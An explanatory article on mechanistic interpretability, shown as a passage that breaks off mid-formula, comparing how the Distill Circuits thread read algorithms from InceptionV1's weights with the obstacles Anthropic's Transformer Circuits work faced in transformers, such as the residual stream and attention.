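# What the InceptionV1 circuits project passed on to research on transformer circuits

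## What were the two projects, and how do the networks they studied differ?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain, part by part, how a trained neural network produces its output. A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions. An automatic training process sets the numbers it multiplies by, called weights, so nobody knows beforehand what any one weight is for.

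The Circuits thread, a series of papers published in the online journal Distill from March 2020 to April 2021, examined the internal workings of a single image classifier, InceptionV1. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, started its Transformer Circuits Thread in December 2021 to attempt the same for language models, which have a different internal design called the transformer. Chris Olah worked on both projects. The second project adopted much of the first one's vocabulary, but it is less clear how much of the method it kept.

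### The Distill Circuits thread

Olah began trying to explain single neurons by their weights in 2018. Two years later, he and five colleagues at OpenAI proposed this as a research programme. InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons, which is a lot but few enough for a group to study. The thread's front page on Distill therefore suggests going through the whole model one neuron at a time and trying to understand each neuron and its connections. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) calls this the original project of mechanistic interpretability.

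The InceptionV1 circuits project published short, exploratory articles, some with comments from outside experts such as neuroscientists, and anyone could join the discussion on an open Slack channel. The opening essay set out the research programme. A survey then grouped the 1,056 neurons of the first five layers, and later articles covered particular families of neurons, ways of displaying weights and larger patterns across whole layers. Curves got the most attention. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh, Carter and colleagues (2020) examined how certain neurons respond to curves of different orientations and radii. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out from the weights how the network detects curves, then rebuilt the mechanism by hand.

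### What a convolutional network computes

InceptionV1 takes in a photograph and returns a score for each category in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. About a hundred of the categories are dog breeds, which is why so many of the thread's examples show furry animals.

The photograph enters the network as three grids of numbers, which give the red, green and blue values of each pixel. Each grid is a channel. Every layer turns the channels it receives into a new set of channels. In a convolutional network, one channel counts as one neuron, a single detector that the network applies at every position of the image. The figure of 10,000 neurons counts each detector once, however many positions it covers.

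A neuron's output at one position depends on a small window of the layer before, for example five positions by five. The neuron has one weight for each place in the window and each input channel, and this block of weights is its kernel. The network multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative. That last step is the ReLU (rectified linear unit). Without some such nonlinear step, a stack of layers would amount to a single large multiplication. For output neuron $n$ at position $(x, y)$:

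$$a_n(x,y) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{c}\sum_{i,j} W[i,j,c,n]\; a_c(x+i,\,y+j) + b_n\Big)$$

Here $c$ runs over the input channels and $i, j$ over the positions in the window. The weights between two layers therefore form a four-dimensional array, as Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) point out in *Visualizing Weights*. Its dimensions are horizontal offset, vertical offset, input channel and output channel. For any one input channel and output channel, the weights form a small picture that shows where the earlier neuron excites the later one (positive weights) and where it inhibits it (negative weights). Much of the thread consists of looking at such pictures.

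Neurons in early layers respond to simple things like edges and short lines. Each neuron takes its input from a window of the previous layer, so the patch of the photograph that can affect a neuron grows with depth. Later layers contain neurons for floppy ears, wheels and dog heads. The curve detectors sit fairly early, in a layer called mixed3b, and respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels.

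InceptionV1 also contains nine blocks that each split into four parallel branches with different kernel sizes, and the layer after a block receives the outputs of all four. This design affected where the network's features formed. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues (2021) counted 30 curve-related neurons in mixed3b and found all of them in the branch with 5×5 kernels, which holds only 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. The probability of this happening by chance is less than 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>. They concede that the larger kernels may be part of the reason, though the neighbouring layer also has a 5×5 branch, and that one specializes in colour.

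### The three claims of 2020

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the thread's opening essay, came out on March 10, 2020. It made three claims about neural networks in general, drawing its examples from InceptionV1.

1. **Features.** Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and they correspond to directions. A direction is a linear combination of the neurons in a layer, say 0.8 times one neuron plus 0.6 times another; a single neuron is the simplest case and the one the essay mostly deals with. Researchers can study and understand features rigorously.
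2. **Circuits.** Weights connect features into circuits. A circuit is a piece of the network, often with fewer than a dozen features, together with the weights that run between them. Researchers can study and understand these rigorously too.
3. **Universality.** Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks.

Olah and colleagues modeled this list on three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Biologists kept the first two, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. The group thought it was worth stating a strong version of an idea even if it might prove as wrong as Schwann's third claim, and they called their own three claims "deliberately speculative". They also meant the claims partly as advice about a useful way to look at networks, which makes them harder to refute than they first appear.

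The three claims were not equally well supported. The evidence for features and circuits came from thousands of hours of looking at neurons, and from worked examples such as the curve detectors and a four-layer circuit for dog heads. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, were an awkward exception. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues suspected that the network was representing more features in a layer than the layer had neurons, which they called superposition.

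The InceptionV1 researchers described their own evidence for universality as "anecdotal". They had found a couple of low-level features, including curve detectors, in several image networks (AlexNet, InceptionV1, InceptionV3 and residual networks), and also in models trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, instead of ImageNet. They thought a proper test would require carefully characterizing features in many models and then showing that the same weights connect them in each, which they had not done. All of their examples came from image networks.

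They did not think the circuits programme would collapse if the third claim was false, but the claim mattered a good deal to how the research would proceed. If its strongest form was true, researchers could draw up a kind of periodic table of visual features and reuse it across models. If it was mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few models that were especially important to society and hope that these stopped changing every year. The models that later became most important were transformers, a different type of network from InceptionV1.

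### Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread

Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* is an attempt to reverse engineer transformer language models into computer programs that humans can understand. Its front page reads, "Inspired by the Distill Circuits Thread, we're going to try." The Distill thread is listed at the bottom of the page as the first entry in the series. The new work needed its own website because Distill had gone on hiatus in July 2021.

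Olah is the only one of the Distill thread's nine contributors who also signed the new thread's first paper, which has 25 authors. Four of the other 24 (Dario Amodei, Amanda Askell, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish) appear in the acknowledgements of *Zoom In*. Shan Carter, another Distill contributor, is listed with Olah as an author of Anthropic's later *Circuit Tracing* (2025), according to Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*.

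In that first paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) laid out how they thought about the new architecture. They wrote that the Circuits approach had to be "significantly rethought" for language models, for reasons that depend on what a transformer does.

### What a transformer computes

A language model of this kind takes in a text and predicts what comes next. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 of them in the models that Elhage and colleagues studied). It then uses a table called the embedding to replace each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. Each token position carries its own running vector, called the residual stream, through the network. This vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

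The network then works through a series of blocks; GPT-3 has 96. Each block contains an attention layer and, after it, an MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron"). Both do their work in the same manner: they read the vector through a linear map, compute something, and add the result back on. Nothing replaces the vector. At the end it is simply the sum of the original embedding and everything that the layers have added:

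$$x_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{embedding}} + \sum_{\text{blocks}} \big(\text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}\big)$$

A last matrix, the unembedding, turns the final vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's score, the more probable the model makes it as the next token. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no blocks, only the embedding and unembedding. It predicts the next token from the current one alone, so the best it can do is learn which tokens tend to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often comes after "Barack".

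Everything beyond that needs attention heads, which move information from one position to another. An attention layer runs several heads independently and adds up their results. For each position, a head computes a score for that position and every earlier one, turns the scores into fractions that sum to one, and uses the fractions to mix information from those positions into the current one. For example, if a text contains "keep" and, a little later, "in", a head can attend from "in" back to "keep" and raise the model's score for "mind" as the next token. Two matrices govern this process. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Olah describes them as the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit, which determines what information it reads there and writes to the current position.

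The MLP layers contain neurons in the ordinary sense. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, applies a nonlinear function and adds its contribution back. It does this separately at each token position. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so a layer in a model with a 10,000-dimensional stream would have about 40,000 neurons, four times the number in all of InceptionV1.

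The two architectures differ in the properties that the Distill method relied on. InceptionV1 connects each position to its neighbours with a kernel that is the same for every image, whereas a transformer's attention heads compute the connections between positions afresh for each text. A neuron in InceptionV1 takes its input from the previous layer's neurons, which a researcher may already have identified, but a neuron in a transformer takes its input from the residual stream, to which every earlier layer has added something. Residual networks for images also add up the outputs of their layers, and Voss and colleagues in the Distill group had already guessed in *Branch Specialization* that such a running sum might be unusually polysemantic.

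Elhage and colleagues began with the easiest case they could find, transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers. They had made much less progress on MLP neurons than on attention heads, and called this a major weakness because MLP layers hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Researchers on the Distill thread had studied neurons almost exclusively, but in the successor project Elhage and colleagues started with attention heads, which have no neurons.

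The main papers that followed, with dates from RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated relay of the site's feed, are these:

- December 22, 2021: *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, on small models that contain only attention heads.
- March 8, 2022: *In-Context Learning and Induction Heads*, on heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it.
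- September 14, 2022: *Toy Models of Superposition*, on why polysemantic neurons arise.
- October 4, 2023: *Towards Monosemanticity*, which uses a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned directions) to extract features from a one-layer transformer.
- May 21, 2024: *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which applies the same tool to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.
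- March 27, 2025: *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which trace the steps of a computation on single prompts.
- July 29, 2025: *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, on connections between features that arise only because their directions overlap.

The thread was still active in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), from June, includes a new variant of the sparse autoencoder.

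The InceptionV1 work left its successors ten ideas and techniques to keep, change or drop:

| Idea or technique | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Feature | A property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction |
| Circuit | A set of features and the connections between them that together carry out a computation |
| Motif | An abstract pattern that recurs in many circuits |
| Universality | The claim that similar features and circuits form in different models and tasks |
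| Polysemantic neuron | A neuron that responds to several unrelated things |
| Superposition | The representation of more features than a layer has dimensions, by means of overlapping directions |
| Feature visualization | Optimizing an input image so that it strongly activates a chosen neuron or direction |
| Reading weights | Working out an algorithm from the weights between neurons whose meaning one already knows |
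| Expanded weights | The product of successive weight matrices, which shows how one interpretable unit acts on another |
| Hand-built circuit | A copy of a circuit with weights that a researcher sets by hand, as a test of the explanation |

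## How were algorithms read from InceptionV1's weights?

Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, split the work into understanding every neuron and then understanding the weights that connect them. The weights come second because they mean little on their own. A weight of 0.7 between two unstudied neurons shows only that one increases the other's activation. If a researcher knows that the earlier neuron responds to short curves and the later one to long curves, the weight helps explain how the network detects curves.

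The InceptionV1 researchers worked out the curve detectors in layer mixed3b more fully than any other example. These detectors are only a few layers deep, so it is practical to trace every chain of neurons back to the pixels.

### How the network assembles a curve

Ten neurons in mixed3b detect curves, each in its own orientation, such as an arch, a bowl or a tilt in between. Cammarata and colleagues also found curve neurons in the two layers before mixed3b and in the one after it. Those in mixed3a, the layer directly before, are cruder. Unlike the mixed3b detectors, each also fires weakly for curves rotated 180 degrees from its own orientation, a response Cammarata and colleagues call an echo.

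Olah and colleagues report in *Zoom In* that the mixed3b detectors get most of their input from these early curve detectors and from line detectors. The kernel linking an early curve detector to a mixed3b detector is a five-by-five grid of weights. When the two detectors have the same orientation, the large positive weights form the curve that the later detector responds to, and the weights around it are slightly negative or close to zero.

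This layout follows from the geometry of curves. Through a small enough window, any smooth curve looks like a short, slightly bent piece running along the tangent at that point. An early curve detector responds to a piece like that. The later detector's weighted sum over the 25 positions is large when short pieces appear in all the places that a longer curve would pass through. Olah and colleagues describe this as looking for a "tangent curve" at each point.

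A finer detail in the weights supports this reading. An arc's tangent changes direction along its length, so an early detector with a slightly different tilt should fit one end better than the other. Olah and colleagues often found stronger positive weights on the side of the curve where the early detector is better aligned.

Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights at every point along the curve. These weights presumably remove the mixed3b detectors' echoes. A bowl weakly activates the early arch detector but strongly activates the early bowl detector, whose negative weights cancel the false signal.

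### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, and the grid is three by three to keep the sums short. Suppose that an early arch detector connects to a later arch detector through this kernel, and that the later detector adds a constant of −3:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2 & -1 \\ 2 & -1 & 2 \\ -1 & -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The three weights of 2 form a small arch. Now take two images. In one, the early detector fires with strength 1 at three positions that also form an arch. In the other, it fires just as strongly at three positions in a vertical column:

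$$A_{\text{arch}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad A_{\text{column}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

With the constant included, the later detector's two activations are:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(2+2+2-3) = 3 \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(2-1-1-3) = \mathrm{ReLU}(-3) = 0$$

The later detector fires for the arch and stays silent for the column, although the early detector was equally active in both.

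The early bowl detector, which responds to the opposite orientation, has its own kernel. Suppose this kernel has a weight of −2 at each of the three arch positions, and that a crinkled texture makes the bowl detector fire there with strength 0.5 while the early arch detector fires with strength 1. The bowl detector adds 3 × 0.5 × (−2) = −3. The total is now 6 − 3 − 3 = 0, so the later detector does not fire. A real mixed3b detector does the same kind of sum with 25 positions and far more input channels.

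### Expanded weights

The five-by-five grid is not something the network stores. The curve detectors sit in a branch that works in two stages. A 1×1 convolution mixes the channels at each position and squeezes them into a much smaller number, called a bottleneck, and a 5×5 convolution then works on the result. The InceptionV1 researchers multiplied the two together. If $U$ holds the weights of the 1×1 convolution, $V$ those of the 5×5 convolution, and $k$ runs over the bottleneck channels, then the weight from input channel $c$ to output channel $n$ at offset $(i, j)$ is:

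$$W[i,j,c,n] = \sum_k U[c,k]\; V[i,j,k,n]$$

This product is an example of the expanded weights in *Visualizing Weights*. Voss and colleagues skip over the bottleneck because its few channels carry so much information that they are often polysemantic, whereas the wider layer before it has neurons that people can interpret.

The expanded weights leave out the ReLU that the network applies to each bottleneck channel. They match the network when the channel's total input is positive, but if the total is −2, the network passes on zero while the expanded weights pass on −2. Cammarata and colleagues are therefore making an approximation when they treat the total input of a mixed3b curve detector as a linear function of mixed3a.

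Voss and colleagues replace every nonlinear operation with the closest linear one and then compute the gradient, rather than multiplying matrices by hand. The gradient is how much the later neuron's output changes for a unit change in the earlier neuron's. For a linear function, the gradient is the weight itself. With this method, researchers also don't need to find out how an unfamiliar model stores its weights.

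The same idea covers features that are directions instead of single neurons. Write the earlier direction as a row of numbers $n_1$, with one number per input channel, and the later direction as a row $n_2$. At each offset, the strength of the connection is

$$n_1 W n_2^{T}$$

which is a single number. Take a direction made of 0.8 times one input neuron plus 0.6 times another. If the weights from those two neurons to some output neuron are 1 and −0.5, the connection from the direction to that neuron is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.5. When both directions are single neurons, the formula simply picks one entry out of $W$.

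Leaving out ReLUs can also hide a connection completely. InceptionV1 has neurons called high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine texture on one side and smooth texture on the other. Boundary detectors such as neuron 345 of mixed3b take input from these, and respond whichever side the fine texture is on. Let $x$ be the amount by which the left side is more finely textured than the right. In simplified form, one high-low detector outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, its mirror image outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, and the boundary detector adds them. The sum is 2 both when $x = 2$ and when $x = -2$. Without the ReLUs the sum is $x + (-x)$, which is always zero. Voss and colleagues show this happening in the real network. In the expanded weights, neuron 89 of the layer conv2d2 appears to have almost no effect on the boundary detector, but it actually excites or inhibits the detector depending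 on the image. One remedy they mention is to compute the gradient for a particular image.

### Rebuilding the curve detectors by hand

A researcher who looks at enough weight diagrams can probably find a pleasing story in some of them, so the InceptionV1 researchers used a stricter test and wrote the weights themselves. For *Curve Circuits*, Olah made an artificial network based on the explanation, and Cammarata expanded it. Olah's slides describe a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers. Edge detectors feed short-line detectors, which feed detectors for longer lines and early curves, and those feed the final curve detectors. The learned version of this circuit has about 50,000 parameters.

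Cammarata, Goh and colleagues then ran both sets of curve detectors on the same computer-drawn curves, varying radius and orientation, and compared the activations. They report that the artificial detectors "approximate the natural ones" across that range. *Zoom In* describes them as "significantly" mimicking the originals. Both descriptions are qualitative, and readers have to judge the similarity by eye from side-by-side activation maps.

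The interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* has Olah calling the ability to hand-write weights "a very high standard for understanding systems". It is a high standard, since a wrong account of the mechanism would be unlikely to produce a working curve detector. But it shows that the explanation is enough to detect curves, which is weaker than showing that the explanation covers everything the learned neurons do. The handwritten detectors did not cope well with changes in colour and texture, and the learned ones do. So the explanation seems to have the geometry right and to miss at least part of what makes the original robust on real photographs. (The InceptionV1 researchers also ran tests that did not involve weights, which looked only at what the neurons respond to.)

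### The dog-head circuit

The curve circuit described above links two neighbouring layers and detects a simple shape. Olah and colleagues also traced a circuit for dog heads across four layers. The network eventually has neurons that respond to a dog's head whether it faces left or right. These neurons detect heads in a more orderly way than by responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout, which would be easier.

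For three layers it keeps two mirrored pathways, one for heads that face left and one for heads that face right. At each step the pathways inhibit each other. In the last layer, neurons add the two together and respond to both. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases". A stripped-down version, with $L$ and $R$ for the evidence in each direction, looks like this:

$$L' = \mathrm{ReLU}(L - R), \qquad R' = \mathrm{ReLU}(R - L), \qquad \text{head} = L' + R'$$

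If only one kind of evidence is present ($L = 1$, $R = 0$), the output is 1. If both are equally strong, the output is 0. This is why Olah and colleagues say the circuit has some properties of XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The real circuit is less clean because eyes, fur and snouts can also reach the later head detectors through shortcuts that bypass both pathways. This toy version has the same weakness as the boundary detectors. Without the ReLUs, the contributions of $L$ and $R$ to the final neuron cancel exactly, so expanded weights across all the layers at once would show nothing, and a researcher has to go through the circuit one layer at a time.

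The spatial layout of the weights gives detail that a list of connected neurons would leave out. For example, one neuron responds to a right-facing head with a neck, and its weights from the right-facing head detector are positive only on the side where the head should be. In the final step, the two pathways excite the merged neuron from regions that extend in different directions from the centre, so the snouts end up at the same point whichever way the dog faces.

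Olah's slides report a test of this account. Removing one unit, the right-facing head-and-neck detector, caused the network to misclassify animals that face right, as expected from the circuit diagram. The slides give no error rates.

### Weights that rotate with the feature

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* that many neurons in InceptionV1 are rotated, mirrored, enlarged or hue-shifted copies of one another. The ten curve detectors, for example, all work the same way. This saved a great deal of work, because researchers did not have to decipher each one separately.

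The name for this comes from mathematics. A function $f$ is equivariant under a group of transformations $g$ if

$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$$

For the curve detectors, $x$ is a patch of the image and $f(x)$ is the list of ten activations. If the detectors were evenly spaced, they would be 36 degrees apart, and rotating the patch by 36 degrees would give the same list with every number shifted by one place. This is only roughly true of the real detectors. Cammarata and colleagues found gaps between the orientations in mixed3b. Neurons that respond to two orientations at once help to fill these gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* later studied the family again.

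The symmetry also appears in the weights. If $T$ rotates a neuron to the next copy in its family, and turns the kernel along with it, then the connection between two neurons is the same as the connection between their rotated copies:

$$W_{a \to b} = W_{T(a) \to T(b)}$$

Olah and colleagues illustrate this with four early and four later curve detectors, spaced 90 degrees apart. Sixteen kernels connect them, but because of the symmetry, only the angle between the two detectors matters, so there are four different patterns, each in four rotations. An early detector excites the later detector with the same orientation along the tangent and inhibits the one with the opposite orientation. Across the whole curve circuit, equivariance reduces what needs explaining by a factor of about 50. The example is a flattering sample, though, because Olah and colleagues say they chose these detectors for their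 clean weights and even spacing.

A circuit can also introduce or remove a preference for orientation. The high-low frequency detectors get their input from one group of neurons that respond to fine texture and another that respond to smooth texture, and neither group favours an orientation. Each detector applies the same arrangement of weights to the two groups, rotated to a different angle. Circle detectors instead combine curve detectors of every orientation, each with weights on its own part of the rim, so their response doesn't depend on orientation.

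Researchers looking for symmetry might also see it where none exists. Olah and colleagues therefore trained another network on ImageNet and forced half of its neurons to come in 16 rotated copies. If the families in InceptionV1 were real, similar ones should form in a network with rotation built in. In mixed3b they found counterparts to the curve detectors, the boundary detectors, and a family of neurons that detect how fur parts. Because they had not tried to tune the network, it classified images very badly, so the result is evidence about which features form, not how useful they are.

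### What made the weights readable

The curve and dog-head circuits were easier to read because the neurons at both ends of each connection were understandable. Voss and colleagues compare the weights to the machine code of a compiled program, in which a person has to work out what each stored value stands for before the instructions make sense. They used feature visualizations as automatic variable names, since a picture of a dog's head is much easier to work with than "4b:409". Olah, in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, stresses that these pictures only serve as labels and give some evidence about a neuron, and that confidence requires detailed study like that of the curve detectors.

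Reading algorithms from weights fails when neurons have several meanings. If one neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can tell from the weight alone which of them matter.

The weights are also easy to interpret visually. The grid of weights between two neurons has the same horizontal and vertical axes as the photograph, so a researcher can compare it directly with what the neuron detects. For example, window features excite the car detector from the top of its grid and wheel features excite it from the bottom, an arrangement that people can recognize as a car without mathematical training.

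Finally, the neurons in each of these connections were in adjacent layers, or separated only by a bottleneck. Expanded weights can also be computed across more layers. Voss and colleagues found that these often form smooth shapes, like drawings of electron orbitals, but did not know how to interpret them. The further apart the layers are, the more ReLUs the product leaves out, and the boundary detectors show that this can be misleading even at a distance of two layers.

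### How much of InceptionV1 this explained

Even in the best cases, the diagrams show only the largest weights. Each neuron also has many small weights, too many for anyone to inspect. Voss and colleagues say they do not know how much these matter, but the existence of polysemantic neurons makes them suspect that the small weights could be important.

*Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* used an algorithm to score every connection in AlexNet, an older image classifier, by its contribution to one category, then removed those with the lowest scores. The median category needed just 5.0% of the connections to reach 85% of the full network's score on a measure of how well the reduced circuit stands in for the original. This gives some support to reading only large weights, but connections can be important without being large, and the remaining 15%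 of the score depended on the connections that were removed.

Another approach is to compress the weights before reading them. Voss and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of numbers as the sum of a few components. For six high-low frequency detectors, two components (one for fine texture and one for smooth) accounted for much of the structure. But a component may be polysemantic, and components don't line up with the ReLUs, which act on single neurons. Each neuron also gets its own set of components, so the explanations are hard to combine into an account of the whole model.

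In slides from 2020, Olah wrote that the group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", with around 80% coverage in the early layers. The group had worked through far fewer circuits weight by weight. Olah also wrote that no one fully understood any non-trivial neural network.

Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months on it, and by the end they thought a complete study of its ten neurons would fill a book. They did not see this as a reason to give up on understanding the whole network, because they had understood the basics of the curve detectors at first glance, and in their experience this is usually possible for a family of neurons. That may be true of what a neuron responds to, but it is a less convincing guide to the work needed to explain how the network computes that response, which for the curves meant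 tracing the weights back through five layers.

In his slides, Olah lists extending the method to very large models as an open problem. He suggests either finding units of organization larger than single circuits, or studying only the differences between one network and the next, so that researchers would not have to start again with every new model.

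## Why could a transformer's weights not be read in the same way?

The InceptionV1 method relied on weights that connect one understandable neuron to another. In a transformer, no weights directly connect the neurons of one MLP layer to those of the next, because everything passes through the residual stream. A neuron's output weights therefore lead to a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers rather than to another neuron.

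### The residual stream has no privileged basis

Elhage and colleagues argue that there is no reason to expect a single number in the stream to mean anything, so it may not help to treat each one as a neuron and collect the texts that make, say, the 345th number large. Every layer reads the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and writes to it by adding the output of another matrix. If someone rotated the stream's vectors and rotated all of these matrices to match, every number in the stream would change, but the model would make the same predictions. Elhage and colleagues therefore say that the stream has no privileged basis, meaning that nothing in the architecture makes one set of coordinate axes different from any other.

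A stream with two dimensions is enough to show this. Suppose that an early neuron, when it fires with strength 1, adds the vector $w$ to the stream, and that a later neuron reads the stream with the weights $r$:

$$w = (2, 0), \qquad r = (3, 1), \qquad r \cdot w = 3 \times 2 + 1 \times 0 = 6$$

The later neuron receives an input of 6. Now rotate both vectors by 45 degrees, which turns any $(a, b)$ into $\big(\tfrac{a-b}{\sqrt2}, \tfrac{a+b}{\sqrt2}\big)$:

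$$w' = (\sqrt2, \sqrt2), \qquad r' = (\sqrt2, 2\sqrt2), \qquad r' \cdot w' = 2 + 4 = 6$$

Before the rotation, the early neuron seemed to use only the first coordinate, and afterwards it uses both equally. The later neuron receives 6 either way, and only that number here affects what the model does.

A ReLU breaks this symmetry. If two neurons have total inputs $(1, -1)$, the ReLU replaces the negative number with zero and gives $(1, 0)$. If the same vector first goes through the 45-degree rotation, it becomes $(\sqrt2, 0)$, which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$. The results differ, so rotating the inputs of a ReLU layer changes what the network computes, even if the outputs are rotated back. This encourages features to line up with single neurons during training, because a ReLU can set one feature to zero without affecting another if each has its own axis. The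 InceptionV1 researchers could therefore start with neurons and expect many of them to make sense. A transformer's MLP neurons also have a privileged basis (they usually use GeLU, a smoothed relative of ReLU), as do its tokens and attention patterns.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested the argument by rotating a trained model. They had first replaced its normalization step, which rescales the stream before each layer uses it, with a version that treats all directions alike. The model's average prediction error was about 3.02 nats (a unit of information). Random rotations tended to increase this error, but by far less than the usual difference between two training runs with different random starting weights.

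Elhage, Lasenby and Olah ran this experiment because the coordinates of a real model's stream do not look arbitrary. Tim Dettmers had found that some coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other. In a model with 200 million parameters, they found 20 to 60 such outliers among the 1,280 coordinates of a typical layer. They then trained models with a random rotation between the stream and the layers, and these models performed just as well. When every layer shared the same rotation, the outliers appeared in the coordinates that the layers used for computing, not in those of the stream. They tentatively suspect that the cause is Adam, a common training algorithm that scales the update to each weight separately and so treats the axes as special. Training can apparently make some coordinates unusual even though the model does not need them to be. The experiments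 investigated why the outliers line up with coordinates and left open what they represent.

### Virtual weights

The residual stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons using it. If each MLP layer has four neurons per stream dimension, then by the middle of a 50-layer model, 100 neurons per dimension have written to the stream, and as many will read from it later. These neurons cannot each have their own direction in the stream. Elhage and colleagues expected vectors like this, which sit between much larger layers, to be unusually hard to interpret.

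Elhage and colleagues treat the stream as the Distill group treated InceptionV1's bottlenecks, and multiply the weights on either side of it. If $W_O$ holds the output weights of an earlier layer and $W_I$ the input weights of a later one, then the virtual weights between them are

$$W_{\text{virtual}} = W_I W_O$$

Each entry is the dot product of one read vector and one write vector, like the 6 in the example above, so it does not depend on the choice of coordinates. Because layers only add to the stream, virtual weights exist between any two layers, however far apart. The product leaves out only the normalization, which rescales the vector along the way. Expanded weights in InceptionV1, by contrast, left out a ReLU for every layer they crossed.

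A model with 50 layers of 40,000 neurons each has about 2 trillion virtual weights, 1.6 billion for each of its 1,225 pairs of layers. A virtual weight also covers only the direct connection between two neurons. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads clear space in the stream by reading something and writing its negative. The virtual weight between an early neuron and a late one stays large even if a layer in between has erased what the early neuron wrote, so a researcher has to notice separately that the two effects cancel.

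### Connections that depend on the text

Multiplying weights through the stream would be enough if all layers worked on one token at a time. Attention heads, however, connect different positions, and they compute each connection afresh from the vectors at the two positions. For the current position $i$ and an earlier (or the same) position $j$:

$$s_{ij} = x_i^{T} W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

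Here $x_i$ is the residual stream at position $i$, $s_{ij}$ is the score, and $A_{ij}$ is the fraction of its attention that the head gives to position $j$. A softmax turns the scores into these fractions. In practice, each of the head's two matrices is a product of two others. For $W_{QK}$, one matrix produces a query from the current position, the other produces a key from the earlier position, and the score is the dot product of the query and key. For $W_{OV}$, one matrix extracts a value and the other writes the result to the stream.

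The score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each of the two vectors separately. Someone reading InceptionV1 could interpret a weight as one neuron's effect on another, but an entry of $W_{QK}$ describes only how the content of the current position and the content of the earlier one jointly affect the score. The weights also give no spatial picture, since "In" may attend to "keep" three tokens back in one text and thirty tokens back in the next.

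The formulas are helpful in that $W_{QK}$ affects only the fractions, and once those are known, the rest of the head is a fixed matrix.

### The neurons themselves

All of this still assumes that the neurons at either end are understandable. In vision models they often were, but in language models Elhage and colleagues found it much harder to form hypotheses about what a neuron does. The exception was a group of neurons about 5% of the way through the model that often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

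There were good theoretical reasons to expect MLP neurons to each have a single meaning. They have a privileged basis. They also outnumber the residual stream's dimensions, and information can bypass them, both of which should reduce the pressure on a neuron to take on several meanings. The theory of superposition tries to explain why MLP neurons are polysemantic anyway.

MLP layers hold two-thirds of the parameters because each usually has twice as many weights as an attention layer. With a stream of dimension $d$ and $4d$ neurons, an MLP layer has $4d^2$ input weights and $4d^2$ output weights, or $8d^2$ in total. The heads of an attention layer together usually have four matrices of $d^2$ weights each (for queries, keys, values and output), or $4d^2$ in total. Elhage and colleagues thought that researchers could understand even less than the remaining third of a large model without understanding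 its neurons, because many heads interact with MLP layers.

### Reading tables of tokens instead

The small attention-only models studied instead typically had 12 heads per layer, each working in 64 dimensions. No layer of such a model contains interpretable neurons, but the units at its two ends, the input tokens and the scores for output tokens, are interpretable.

To connect these ends, Elhage and colleagues imagine running the model twice. On the first run, they record how much each head attends to each position. On the second, the heads reuse these recorded attention patterns instead of computing new ones. Every remaining step is then an addition or a multiplication by a fixed number, so the output scores are a linear function of the input tokens. The Distill group had mentioned a similar remedy for ReLUs, which was to work out the weights as they apply to one particular image.

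A product of sums can then be multiplied out, like $(1 + a)b = b + ab$. Take a model with one attention layer, and let $t_j$ be a list with a 1 for the token at position $j$ and zeros for all others. $W_E$ is the embedding and $W_U$ the unembedding. The scores for the next token after position $i$ are

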